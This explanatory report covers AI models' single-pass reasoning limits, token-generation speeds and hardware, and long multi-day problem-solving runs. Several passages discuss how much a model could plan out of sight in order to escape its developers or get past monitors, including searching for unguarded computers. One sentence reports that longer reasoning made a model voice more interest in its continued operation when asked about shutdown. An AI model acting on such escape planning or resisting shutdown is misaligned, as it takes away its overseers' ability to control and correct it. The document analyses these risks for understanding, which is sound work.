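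Newer results are much higher. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run of 37 tests in September 2026, with a prompt that told the model to give its final answer immediately. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) The model used no reasoning tokens. Some of its scores on tasks with short answers were:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra, answering at once |
|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 100% |
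| ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles | 92% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles on a grid) | 15% |

The mathematics problems appear to be nearly the same set that Greenblatt used. With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score on them rose by about 12 points, to nearly 90%. Opus 4.5 scored about the same with thousands of tokens of written reasoning, which would take a minute or more to write at typical speeds. The prompts differed, and a newer model may have seen more of the problems in training, but in less than a year models seem to have become able to do in a single pass much of what used to require written reasoning. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, however, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

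Astra's time horizon is hard to estimate because the model got almost everything right on ten of the tests. A direct fit to the short-answer results gives two and a half hours. The post's author considered this uninformative, added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The author's final estimate is 15 to 40 minutes. The author also cites a 30-minute estimate for mathematics alone from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

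One reader objected to the imaginary tests, and the estimate depends heavily on them. The mathematics figure is probably the better guide to the trend. The increase from three and a half minutes to thirty is about three doublings, and it took less than a year. But these horizons are for tasks the model fails half the time. For an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon is only about a minute and a half.

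Human time is also a poor measure of serial steps. A person counts forty replies one after another, while a network can add them up in parallel, so a task that takes a person twenty minutes may need only a short chain of operations. The post on cache sharing describes a test that comes closer to measuring the length of that chain. A program generates a long list of small calculations, such as "b = b - d", in which each result depends on earlier ones. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, but it could sometimes predict the final number by statistical shortcuts without doing every step. In versions designed to block these shortcuts, all the models did worse, but Astra was still ahead by a factor of about three.

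That lead is surprising if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It might come from a deeper design than public statements suggest, or from training that makes better use of the same layers. Either way, depth alone doesn't predict how much serial work a model does.

Long plans seem to be harder to fit into a pass than short problems. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models' internal vectors for signs of later reasoning across a range of tasks. They found that the models planned only a short way ahead, although earlier studies had detected some planning before the written reasoning began. Such probes can miss information stored in a form they weren't built to detect, but the result fits the low scores on Sudoku and KenKen, where filling in one square affects what can go in the others.

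### Whether training has already done the thinking

Someone who believes a model can decide instantly can accept all these limits and reply that they don't matter. Training involves an enormous amount of computation over weeks or months, much of it sequential. If the model worked out during training what to do in a certain situation, then once deployed it only has to recognise the situation and recall the answer, and one pass is enough for that.

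There is good evidence that models sometimes recall memorised answers. When Greenblatt tried older, widely published competition problems, Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of them without written steps, and did about as well on hard ones as on easy ones. A model working out the answers should do worse on the hard ones, so Opus 4.5 had most likely memorised many of them. Greenblatt left the older problems out for this reason.

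Training can also reduce the number of steps a model needs. Sheffield and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which developers train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning inside one pass. The network gets no deeper, but it learns to reach the same answer in fewer steps. They also suggest that a shallow model could learn skills it would never have found on its own by training on a deeper model's outputs. The deeper model would then do the slow thinking before the new one is deployed.

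Training cannot prepare a separate answer for every situation. Suppose each of the forty replies stated only whether the guest is vegetarian. There would be 2^40 possible folders, about 1.1 trillion, or roughly one for every weight in a model the size of Kimi K2.6. With allergies, arrival times and feuds included, there are far more possible folders than training could cover. For a folder it has never seen, the model needs a general procedure, which has to run after it has read the folder.

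A model can carry out some procedures in one pass. Counting the vegetarians on a guest list takes a few rounds of addition, so a model could learn to do it immediately for any list. Planning the cooking timetable is harder because one decision can affect several others. If the lasagne goes in the oven at five, the bread has to go in earlier, and somebody may have to start the dough before the shopping arrives. Training can teach the model good habits for this, such as starting with the dish that takes longest, but the model still has to work out the timetable for each meal. If that takes more successive adjustments than the network can make in one pass, the model has to write some of them down.

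An AI that wants to escape its developers because of a disposition from training might "decide" to do so in a single pass, or might in a sense have decided months earlier. It would still have to work out a plan from what it finds after deployment. Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but think it may eventually have to pick one and improve it step by step.

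Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much planning a model could do out of sight. One argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help find a route. Another replied that if the companies are moderately competent, fifteen minutes to an hour is too little for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors. Both could be right, since a model can start carrying out a plan before it has finished making it. A model that habitually looks for unguarded computers could begin the search with its first few tokens, but it would have to wait for the results to learn whether any existed.

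## What sets the speed of token generation

Every token a model writes requires another pass through all its layers. A model that can't work out a plan in one pass therefore depends on how quickly its hardware can run passes one after another. In late 2026, leading models typically write 50 to 100 tokens a second, though one special service reaches 750. Arithmetic usually takes little of the time between tokens, because the chips spend most of it fetching numbers from memory and waiting for one another.

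### One decode step

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. At eight bits per weight it takes up 405 gigabytes, more than a single chip can hold. An operator who wants speed might spread it over 128 chips, putting a slice of every layer on each.

A decode step starts with the vector for the most recent token, a list of 16,384 numbers. For layer 1, each chip reads its slice of the weights, about 25 megabytes, from memory, along with its share of the key-value cache, the stored record of the text so far. Each chip multiplies and adds as the data arrives, but it computes only part of the result. The chips have to exchange their partial sums and add them together before any can continue. They synchronise about three times per layer, then move on to layer 2.

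After layer 126 the model has one new token, perhaps "lasagne", and the chips start again at layer 1. They have to read all 405 gigabytes again, because the small, fast memory inside each processor cannot hold its share of every layer. Unlike in prefill, each reading of the weights normally processes only one token per user.

### Time per token

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, reduce this process to a model they call LIMINAL. They work for Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and wanted to know how fast decode could get on present and future hardware. Their basic formula is:

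time per token = max(compute time, memory time) + exposed latency

Compute time is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined speed. Memory time is the size of the weights and the cache divided by the chips' combined memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data. The formula uses the longer of the two, because a chip can calculate with some weights while it fetches the next ones. Exposed latency is waiting time that the chips can't overlap with other work, and most of it is synchronisation.

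For one user of Llama 405B with a short text, on 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes a second, the parts are:

| Part | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 810 billion operations ÷ (128 × 2.25 × 10^15 a second) | 0.003 ms |
| Memory | 405 GB ÷ (128 × 4 TB a second) | 0.79 ms |
| Synchronisation | 126 layers × 3 × 1.5 microseconds | 0.57 ms |

Memory and synchronisation together take 1.36 milliseconds per token, which gives about 740 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues get 776, but the difference disappears if they used binary terabytes, which are 10% larger.

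Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would make no difference here. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the rate to only about 1,040 tokens a second, because synchronisation would still take 0.57 milliseconds per token. By Amdahl's law, that delay would limit the rate to about 1,760 even with infinitely fast memory. If the chips kept their present memory but each synchronisation took 0.2 microseconds, which Davies and colleagues assume for groups of fewer than 16, the rate would be about 1,150. Doubling the bandwidth as well would raise it to 2,100.

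Speed also grows more slowly than the number of chips. In the study's results, going from 8 chips to 128 raises Llama 405B from 86 tokens a second to 776, a ninefold gain from sixteen times the hardware. A long text slows the 128-chip system only slightly. At 128,000 tokens, the cache adds about 34 gigabytes to the 405 gigabytes the chips already have to read, and the rate drops to 743 tokens a second. The slowdown is larger for a small model on few chips. Llama 3 70B on 8 chips drops from 486 tokens a second to 378.

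### How high the ceiling is

Davies and colleagues also applied their formula to newer, more experimental kinds of memory, and it predicted 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second even with a context of 128,000 tokens. They conclude that hardware can reach 2,000 tokens a second or more without great difficulty, but that 10,000 will need smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

To generate 10,000 tokens a second, Llama 405B would have to produce each token in 0.1 milliseconds. The model's 378 synchronisations would take three quarters of that time even at 0.2 microseconds each, leaving 0.024 milliseconds to read 405 gigabytes. Each of the 128 chips would therefore have to read about 130 terabytes a second. The study's design for a chip with all its memory on the processor comes close, at 117 terabytes a second, but each chip holds only half a gigabyte, so 128 of them couldn't store the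 model.

For many current models, the ceiling may be higher than the study suggests. The study's ceiling for DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, is only 661 tokens a second on the same 128 chips. Most of the model's layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only eight of those and one shared block. The study's formulas include the time to read all 671 billion weights. This is reasonable when there are many users who together need every expert, but too pessimistic for one user. The correction is hard to estimate because the eight experts may be stored on only a few chips, leaving the bandwidth of the others unused.

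The study assumes that chips always fetch the right data in time and that the software adds no overhead. Real services have these delays, so the study's figures are upper limits for the hardware it describes.

### An optimal number of chips

LIMINAL uses the same 1.5 microseconds for every large group of chips. In practice, synchronising more chips takes longer, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, builds a model around this. Erdil worked at the research group Epoch AI and modelled the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. The simplest version, for short texts and models that use all their weights, is:

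time per token = layers × synchronisations per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth)

The square root comes from arranging the chips in a grid, which is the efficient layout. With 100 chips, each synchronisation runs along a row or column of ten. Data travels along that line twice, first to add up the partial sums and then to distribute the total, at about a microsecond per hop. Erdil counts four synchronisations per layer.

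As the operator adds chips, the reading time falls and the synchronisation time rises. Putting Llama 3 70B into the formula, with 80 layers and 16 bits per weight, gives:

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Synchronising | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | about 160 |

The best number is 26. An operator who bought 74 more chips would pay nearly four times as much for a system hardly faster than one with 8. Erdil gives the following maxima for the H100, on the assumption that cost doesn't matter:

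| Model | Chips needed | Most tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (assumed design) | 173 | 56 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so Erdil relied on an outside report from 2023.

For large models at the best number of chips, the formula simplifies to:

shortest time per token ≈ 3 × (layers × synchronisations per layer × time per hop)^(2/3) × (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth)^(1/3)

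The number of layers in a well-designed model grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights. The first bracket therefore grows with the sixth root of the number of weights and the second with the cube root, so their product grows with the square root. A model with four times as many weights takes about twice as long per token. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The best times for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds, compared with predicted times of 4, 11 and 33.

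The cube root also means doubling memory bandwidth makes the model only about 26% faster, compared with 41% in the Llama 405B example. The two studies differ mainly on how long chips take to synchronise. Erdil's fuller model uses timings from Nvidia's communication software. For 128 H100s in 16 servers, it gives about 29 microseconds per synchronisation, nineteen times the figure Davies and colleagues use. With that delay, synchronisation alone would take Llama 405B over 14 milliseconds per token, so it couldn't reach 70 tokens a second with one pass per token.

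Erdil's fuller model therefore puts Llama 405B at no more than 122 tokens a second on 48 chips, even with a method for producing several tokens per pass. That figure is a better guide to what operators could do with H100s and standard software. The figure of 776 tokens a second in *Efficient LLM Inference* is closer to what an operator might get from chips and networks designed for fast synchronisation.

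### Buying speed with idle chips

Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) had been much more optimistic. It concluded that a model can run k² times faster if its operator accepts that the chips do only 1/k of the arithmetic they could. Doubling the cost per token would therefore make the model four times as fast.

A chip's share of a matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the rows and columns of its block of weights, and the number of inputs it handles together. The amount of arithmetic depends on all three, like the volume of a box, while the amount of data the chip has to move depends on two at a time, like the areas of the box's faces. Halving all three dimensions therefore leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. If moving the data limits the speed, the chip finishes in a quarter of the time, and its arithmetic units are idle for half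 of that time.

Steinhardt stated that the rule ignores latency of a few microseconds per layer and would fail once that latency became the bottleneck. Latency starts to matter very early. For a model with 160 sequential matrix multiplications on A100 chips, Steinhardt estimated 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication, or about 0.7 milliseconds for a full pass. Latency accounts for about 1.5 microseconds of each multiplication, or 0.24 milliseconds per pass. Under the rule, running at a tenth of the normal efficiency should make the pass a hundred times faster, but if the latency stays the same, the pass can't become even three times faster.

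In Erdil's model, latency rises as the blocks get smaller, because more chips have to synchronise. Beyond the optimal number of chips, adding more slows token generation. The rule is still a fair approximation for a system that starts far below its maximum, but it doesn't support the idea that a rich operator could make a model a hundred times faster just by using more of the same chips.

### Many users on the same chips

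Operators of large models usually process requests from many users in a batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. On a single H100 with short texts, the arithmetic takes less time than reading the weights until the batch reaches about 300 requests. Up to that point, in theory, the operator can add users without slowing the others down.

In practice, other things slow generation at much smaller batch sizes. The chips exchange more data in partial sums as the batch grows. They must also read a user's separate cache for every token they generate for that user. Erdil calculates the effect of these caches for Mistral Large 2, which has 244 gigabytes of weights. With 100,000 tokens of context, each user's cache is 36 gigabytes, so with seven or more users the chips read more cache than weights. At $2 an hour for each chip, reading the caches alone would cost about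 $6 per million tokens.

Serving more users at once can greatly increase a system's total output while greatly slowing each user. Davies and colleagues report that the 128-chip system generates 776 tokens a second for a single user of Llama 405B with a short context. With as many users as its memory can hold, it generates 337,000 tokens a second in total, more than 400 times as many, but each user gets only 28 a second and so waits about 28 times as long for the same output.

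The last small gain in speed greatly reduces energy efficiency. Slowing Llama 3 70B by about 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, makes room for enough users in the batch to produce nearly thirty times as many tokens per watt.

By Erdil's figures, a sensible setup for Llama 405B on H100s generates 61 tokens a second for each of 58 users and costs $1.31 per million tokens. The fastest setup generates 122 tokens a second but uses 48 chips for one user. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $220 per million tokens, so doubling the speed multiplies the cost by about 170. Few customers would pay that, although an AI developer with an urgent problem might. To match the speeds that companies offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to customers rises with about the cube of its speed.

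### Guessing several tokens ahead

In the formulas so far, each pass produces one token per user. Speculative decoding can produce more than one by using a second, much smaller model to predict what the large one will write. For example, almost any model will predict "degrees" after "Preheat the oven to 180".

The small model quickly writes a few tokens, one after another. The large model then checks them all in a single pass. It can process them in parallel because the guessed tokens are already available, like the input in prefill. For each guess, the software compares the probability p that the large model gives the token with the small model's probability q. It accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The correction ensures that the text has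 exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so its quality is unchanged.

If the software accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses per round, Erdil's formula for the average is:

time per token = (large model's pass + γ × small model's pass) ÷ ((1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α))

Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds in the large model and 1 millisecond in the small one. With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, a round takes 15 milliseconds and yields 3.4 tokens on average. That is about 4.5 milliseconds per token, less than half the time the large model takes alone. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 405B at 16 bits, speculative decoding raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost by only 12%.

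At an acceptance rate of 80%, even unlimited guesses would yield only five tokens per pass on average, because one wrong guess invalidates all the guesses after it. Erdil measured rates between 70% and 90% in the Llama family, depending on the text and the pair of models. Predictable passages, such as the standard phrases of a recipe, go quickly. Passages where the large model produces something the small one would not have predicted still need close to one pass per token, and these may be the most important part of a hard problem.

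Operators can also store each weight with fewer bits, so the chips have less to read. Halving the number of bits reduces the time per token by about 20% in Erdil's model, or more if the weights then fit on a single chip or server. Unlike speculative decoding, using fewer bits can make the AI's answers slightly worse.

### Memory on the processor

Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. Memory on the processor itself, usually a type called SRAM, is much faster because the data travels a very short distance. But it takes up a lot of silicon, so an ordinary chip has room for very little.

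The chip company Groq sells processors of this kind. By Erdil's figures, each has up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, but only 230 megabytes of memory. In 2024 Groq's services were two to three times as fast as the fastest services on Nvidia chips. This agrees well with Erdil's cube-root rule, since the cube root of 24 is about 2.9.

Cerebras, another chip company, goes further by avoiding most of the connections between chips. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer, a disc of silicon about the size of a dinner plate, into many separate chips. Cerebras uses almost the whole wafer as a single chip. According to Cerebras (2026), its WSE-3 wafer has 900,000 processor cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. That is about forty times the combined bandwidth of the 128 chips in the Llama example. Neighbouring cores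 can also exchange partial sums without sending them off the wafer.

Large models still don't fit on one wafer, and the weights of Llama 405B would need ten. Cerebras puts a group of consecutive layers on each wafer and passes the token's vector from one wafer to the next. The wafers work on a token in turn, so this split doesn't in itself make the token faster, but the other wafers can serve different users in the meantime. The advantage is that wafers exchange data only when a token moves between them, while the chips in the Llama example have to synchronise several times in every layer.

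Cerebras's WSE-3 chip could read its entire memory in about two microseconds. If a model had 100 layers and each took that long to read, reading the weights would take 0.2 milliseconds per token. At 750 tokens a second, the highest rate Cerebras has announced for a leading model, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds. Reading weights therefore can't be the main delay any more, and much of the remaining time is probably spent on communication within and between wafers.

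Davies and colleagues found SRAM nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary memory for serving a small model at low speeds, with too little capacity for long contexts. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips with ordinary memory, but the calculation is plausible, since SRAM's bandwidth is wasted on users who don't need the speed. *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, considers customers who will pay more for speed. SRAM machines can serve more of these customers at premium speeds, or serve a few at speeds that ordinary chips can't reach.

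### How the limits moved

In a 2024 forum post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil derived the figure of about 50 tokens a second from two numbers: a matrix multiplication that makes good use of an A100 takes at least 100 microseconds, and a typical large model needs about 200 of them in a row for each token.

The estimate assumes that the operator keeps the chips busy, so it is not a physical limit. According to the same post, an A100 can finish a small multiplication in about 4.5 microseconds if most of its capacity goes unused. Two hundred of those take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second before any delay for communication between chips. In 2025, the essayist Gwern still described the companies that specialise in low latency as "distant also-rans" to Nvidia and its rival AMD in *LLMs can be faster*, but argued that no law of nature limits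 an AI to the speed of human thought.

*Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 13 August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of business customers. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. That is very close to Erdil's estimate from two years earlier, although both the models and the chips had changed. Operators seem to have used better hardware mainly to run larger models and serve more people.

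Cerebras says the fast version has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. If so, the whole fourteenfold gain in generation speed comes from how the hardware runs the model. Complete tasks sped up by less than that.

Days after the Ultrafast announcement, Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a system with three wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) report in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that it doubles the tokens per second that each user gets from a wafer, at about the same cost but with twice the power. Cerebras claims speeds of more than 1,000 tokens a second for models with over 50 trillion weights, partly because a signal now takes 2 microseconds to travel from one wafer to the next. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that the CS-4 generated over 4,400 tokens a second in a test with GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller open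 model.

The company's headline figure, "up to 30x faster than GPUs", deserves less weight because, as The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out, it depends on that one small model and a comparison with unnamed GPU systems. The article also concludes that the wafer is the old design with a faster clock. If GPT-5.6 Sol gained the full factor of two, it would generate about 1,500 tokens a second, but by early December 2026 no company seems to have released a faster tier than Ultrafast for a leading model.

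### Current speeds

Most users get far less than these rates. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 71 tokens a second on one page and 54 on another. Such measurements vary with server load. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, Anthropic's leading one at the time, at 62 tokens a second, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, writes about 103. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 writes 53 tokens a second, according to DeepLearning.AI's news item *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode at about 2.5 times that speed. Open models can run faster because any hardware company may serve them. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6 in May 2026.

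| Model and service | Date of figure | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 2026 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 2026 | about 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | August 2026 | about 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | September 2026 | 54–71 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | late 2026 | 103 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 |
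| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | May 2026 | 981 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on CS-4 | August 2026 | over 4,400 |

A model that generates tokens faster doesn't necessarily finish sooner, because it may write more of them. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) main collection of tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same overall score at their highest settings, but Astra averaged 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 averaged 78,000. At the September speeds, just writing the tokens takes Astra six to eight minutes per task and Fable 5.1 about 21 minutes.

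## How long hard problems take

Leading models mostly take 10 to 20 milliseconds to write a token. The number of tokens they need varies far more, from a few for a recalled fact to a billion for one 2026 attack on a cipher. The wait for an answer therefore depends mostly on how much reasoning the problem needs.

### What extra thinking buys

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used model trained to produce long chains of thought. The training rewarded chains that ended in correct answers. On the AIME, an exam that helps select the US mathematical olympiad team, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained this way, averaged 12%.

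OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against the computation it used per answer. The computation axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the computation by the same factor, and the points lay close to a straight line. The axis had no numbers, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how many tokens each point cost. As a formula, the pattern is roughly:

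accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(thinking tokens)

Here a and b depend on the model and the test, and b is the number of points gained each time the thinking doubles. Suppose a model scores 60% with 10,000 tokens per problem and gains 5 points per doubling. To reach 80%, it needs four doublings, or 160,000 tokens per problem. At 53 tokens a second, the thinking time per problem rises from about 3 minutes to about 50.

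Faster hardware shortens waiting times more than it raises scores. Going from 53 to 750 tokens a second allows 14 times as much thinking in the same time. That is 3.8 doublings, which in this example add about 19 points to the score.

The straight line describes an average over many problems, and individual problems need not follow it. Suppose a tenth of a test's problems need 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, another tenth need 2,000 to 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the token limit then adds ten percentage points to the score, although each problem goes from unsolved to solved at a particular length. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and some problems may be out of the model's reach however long it thinks. So a curve like o1's doesn't help much in predicting how long one unsolved theorem will take.

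Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, controlled how long a model reasoned. They trained an open model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 worked examples. Whenever the model was about to stop, their software could replace the stop marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and forcing the model to continue too often could trap it in a loop.

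Agents can use much larger token budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated network attacks. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

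### When longer thinking hurts

Models do worse on some problems when they reason longer. Gema and colleagues (2025), a team that included Anthropic researchers, collected examples in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that they are two particular varieties, and is asked how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but Claude models got such questions wrong more often as they reasoned longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant probability. OpenAI's models were less affected by distractions, but when a simple question resembled a famous problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution.

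In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, some put less weight on study time, which was a good predictor, and more on weaker ones such as sleep. A few solved examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express more interest in its continued operation when asked about being shut down.

Models tend to write more when they are stuck, so a long chain of thought can accompany a wrong answer without causing it. Gema and colleagues therefore also instructed the models to use particular amounts of reasoning, and accuracy still fell on some tasks. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell more steeply when the models chose the length themselves, so part of that decline may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles. The researchers also picked tasks likely to cause trouble. Their results are compatible with o1's curve, but they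 show that more thinking time doesn't guarantee a better decision.

A related dispute concerned puzzles that need very long answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave models the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Beyond a certain number of discs, accuracy collapsed and the models began to write less reasoning. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the full list of moves, 32,767 for fifteen discs, would not fit within the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several of the models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens.

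At 53 tokens a second and ten tokens per move, writing out the whole solution would take about an hour and three quarters, while writing the program takes a minute and a half at most. Finding a better method can shorten a model's critical path far more than a faster chip would.

Current models can still think for a long time without producing a result. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at each of its five effort settings. The second-highest setting gave the best picture. At the highest, the model used up 128,000 tokens thinking and never produced an image. At its usual speed of about 103 tokens a second, that much thinking takes about 21 minutes.

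### The same score with fewer tokens

Newer models often reach a given score with much less reasoning. OpenAI reported at GPT-5's release in August 2025 that the model got better results than its predecessor, o3, with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software repair test with 76% fewer tokens. At the same speed per token, Opus 4.5 would generate its output in about a quarter of the time.

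The companies made these comparisons themselves, but the independent tests found differences of a similar size, with GPT-6 Astra matching Claude Fable 5.1 using about a third as many tokens.

Waiting times for a fixed problem can therefore fall even if the hardware stays the same, but people respond by giving the models harder problems. In 2023 Steinhardt wrote that models could produce only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck, and made a rough guess that a model in 2030 could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or steer it. By the summer of 2026, models were working on single problems for days of clock time.

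### Problems that take days

One of these runs began with the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all of its zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the bound to 67.2%.

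Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. In the second session, which lasted a day and a half, about 60 subagents (separate copies of the model) each worked on part of the problem. They ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks, and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions together produced 31 million output tokens.

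A more detailed account from Anthropic describes one conversation of 54 hours, spread over three calendar days. This longer figure may include pauses or both sessions. In this account, the copy of Claude in charge did almost no mathematics itself. It gave each subagent a written brief, which usually included its forecast of the result and a list of earlier reports to read first. Subagents that needed those reports had to wait for others to finish them.

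A single stream would have taken 6.8 days to write all 31 million tokens at 53 tokens a second, or 11.5 hours at 750. The actual run used many streams, but they can't all have been writing the whole time. Even if all the tokens came from the day and a half of the second session, the average was about 240 tokens a second, which is the output of four or five streams at 53. Over 54 hours, the average was about 160 a second, or three streams. The subagents probably spent the rest of their time running checks and waiting, or they did not all exist at once.

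Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks on encryption methods that took longer to find, both discovered by a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The first was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to remain secure against quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK relies on. For the smallest version, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

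Finding, developing and verifying the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at customer prices. One copy of the model considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible before another copy made it work. A copy working alone might have abandoned the idea at that point or come back to it later, so 60 hours is a poor estimate of the minimum time needed to solve the problem.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that had seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Claude's early attempts ended with it saying there was nothing easy to find. After an Anthropic researcher told it to look for new ideas, Claude found the central idea in about three days and spent a few more refining it. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but still far too slow to use.

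The AES run took about a week and produced about a billion output tokens. A single stream would have needed 218 days to generate them at 53 tokens a second, or 15 days at 750. The run averaged about 1,650 tokens a second, equivalent to 31 streams running continuously at 53 tokens a second.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a run that used far fewer tokens to reach a more famous result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that they meet a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables. For about 25 years, computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but Claude found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. It found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic does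 not report how long the run took.

| Problem | Clock time | Output tokens | One stream at 53 a second | One stream at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | 1.5 days (second session) | 31 million (both sessions) | 6.8 days | 11.5 hours |
| AES with seven rounds | about a week | 1 billion | 218 days | 15 days |
| 3-SAT | not given | 14 million | 3.1 days | 5.2 hours |

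One line of reasoning could need more or less than the single-stream times. Much of the output came from failed approaches and from copies checking or repeating one another's work. A single stream could skip some of that, but it would have to pursue the different approaches one at a time. Even the AES run's billion tokens are about a thousandth of what the fictional Sable produced in its sixteen hours, counting one vector as one token.

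The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself is harder to time. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 the proof he had produced with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter, which gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Those 41 days begin with a related result from OpenAI and include Alpöge's own thinking. He combined two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work towards the right generalisation, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

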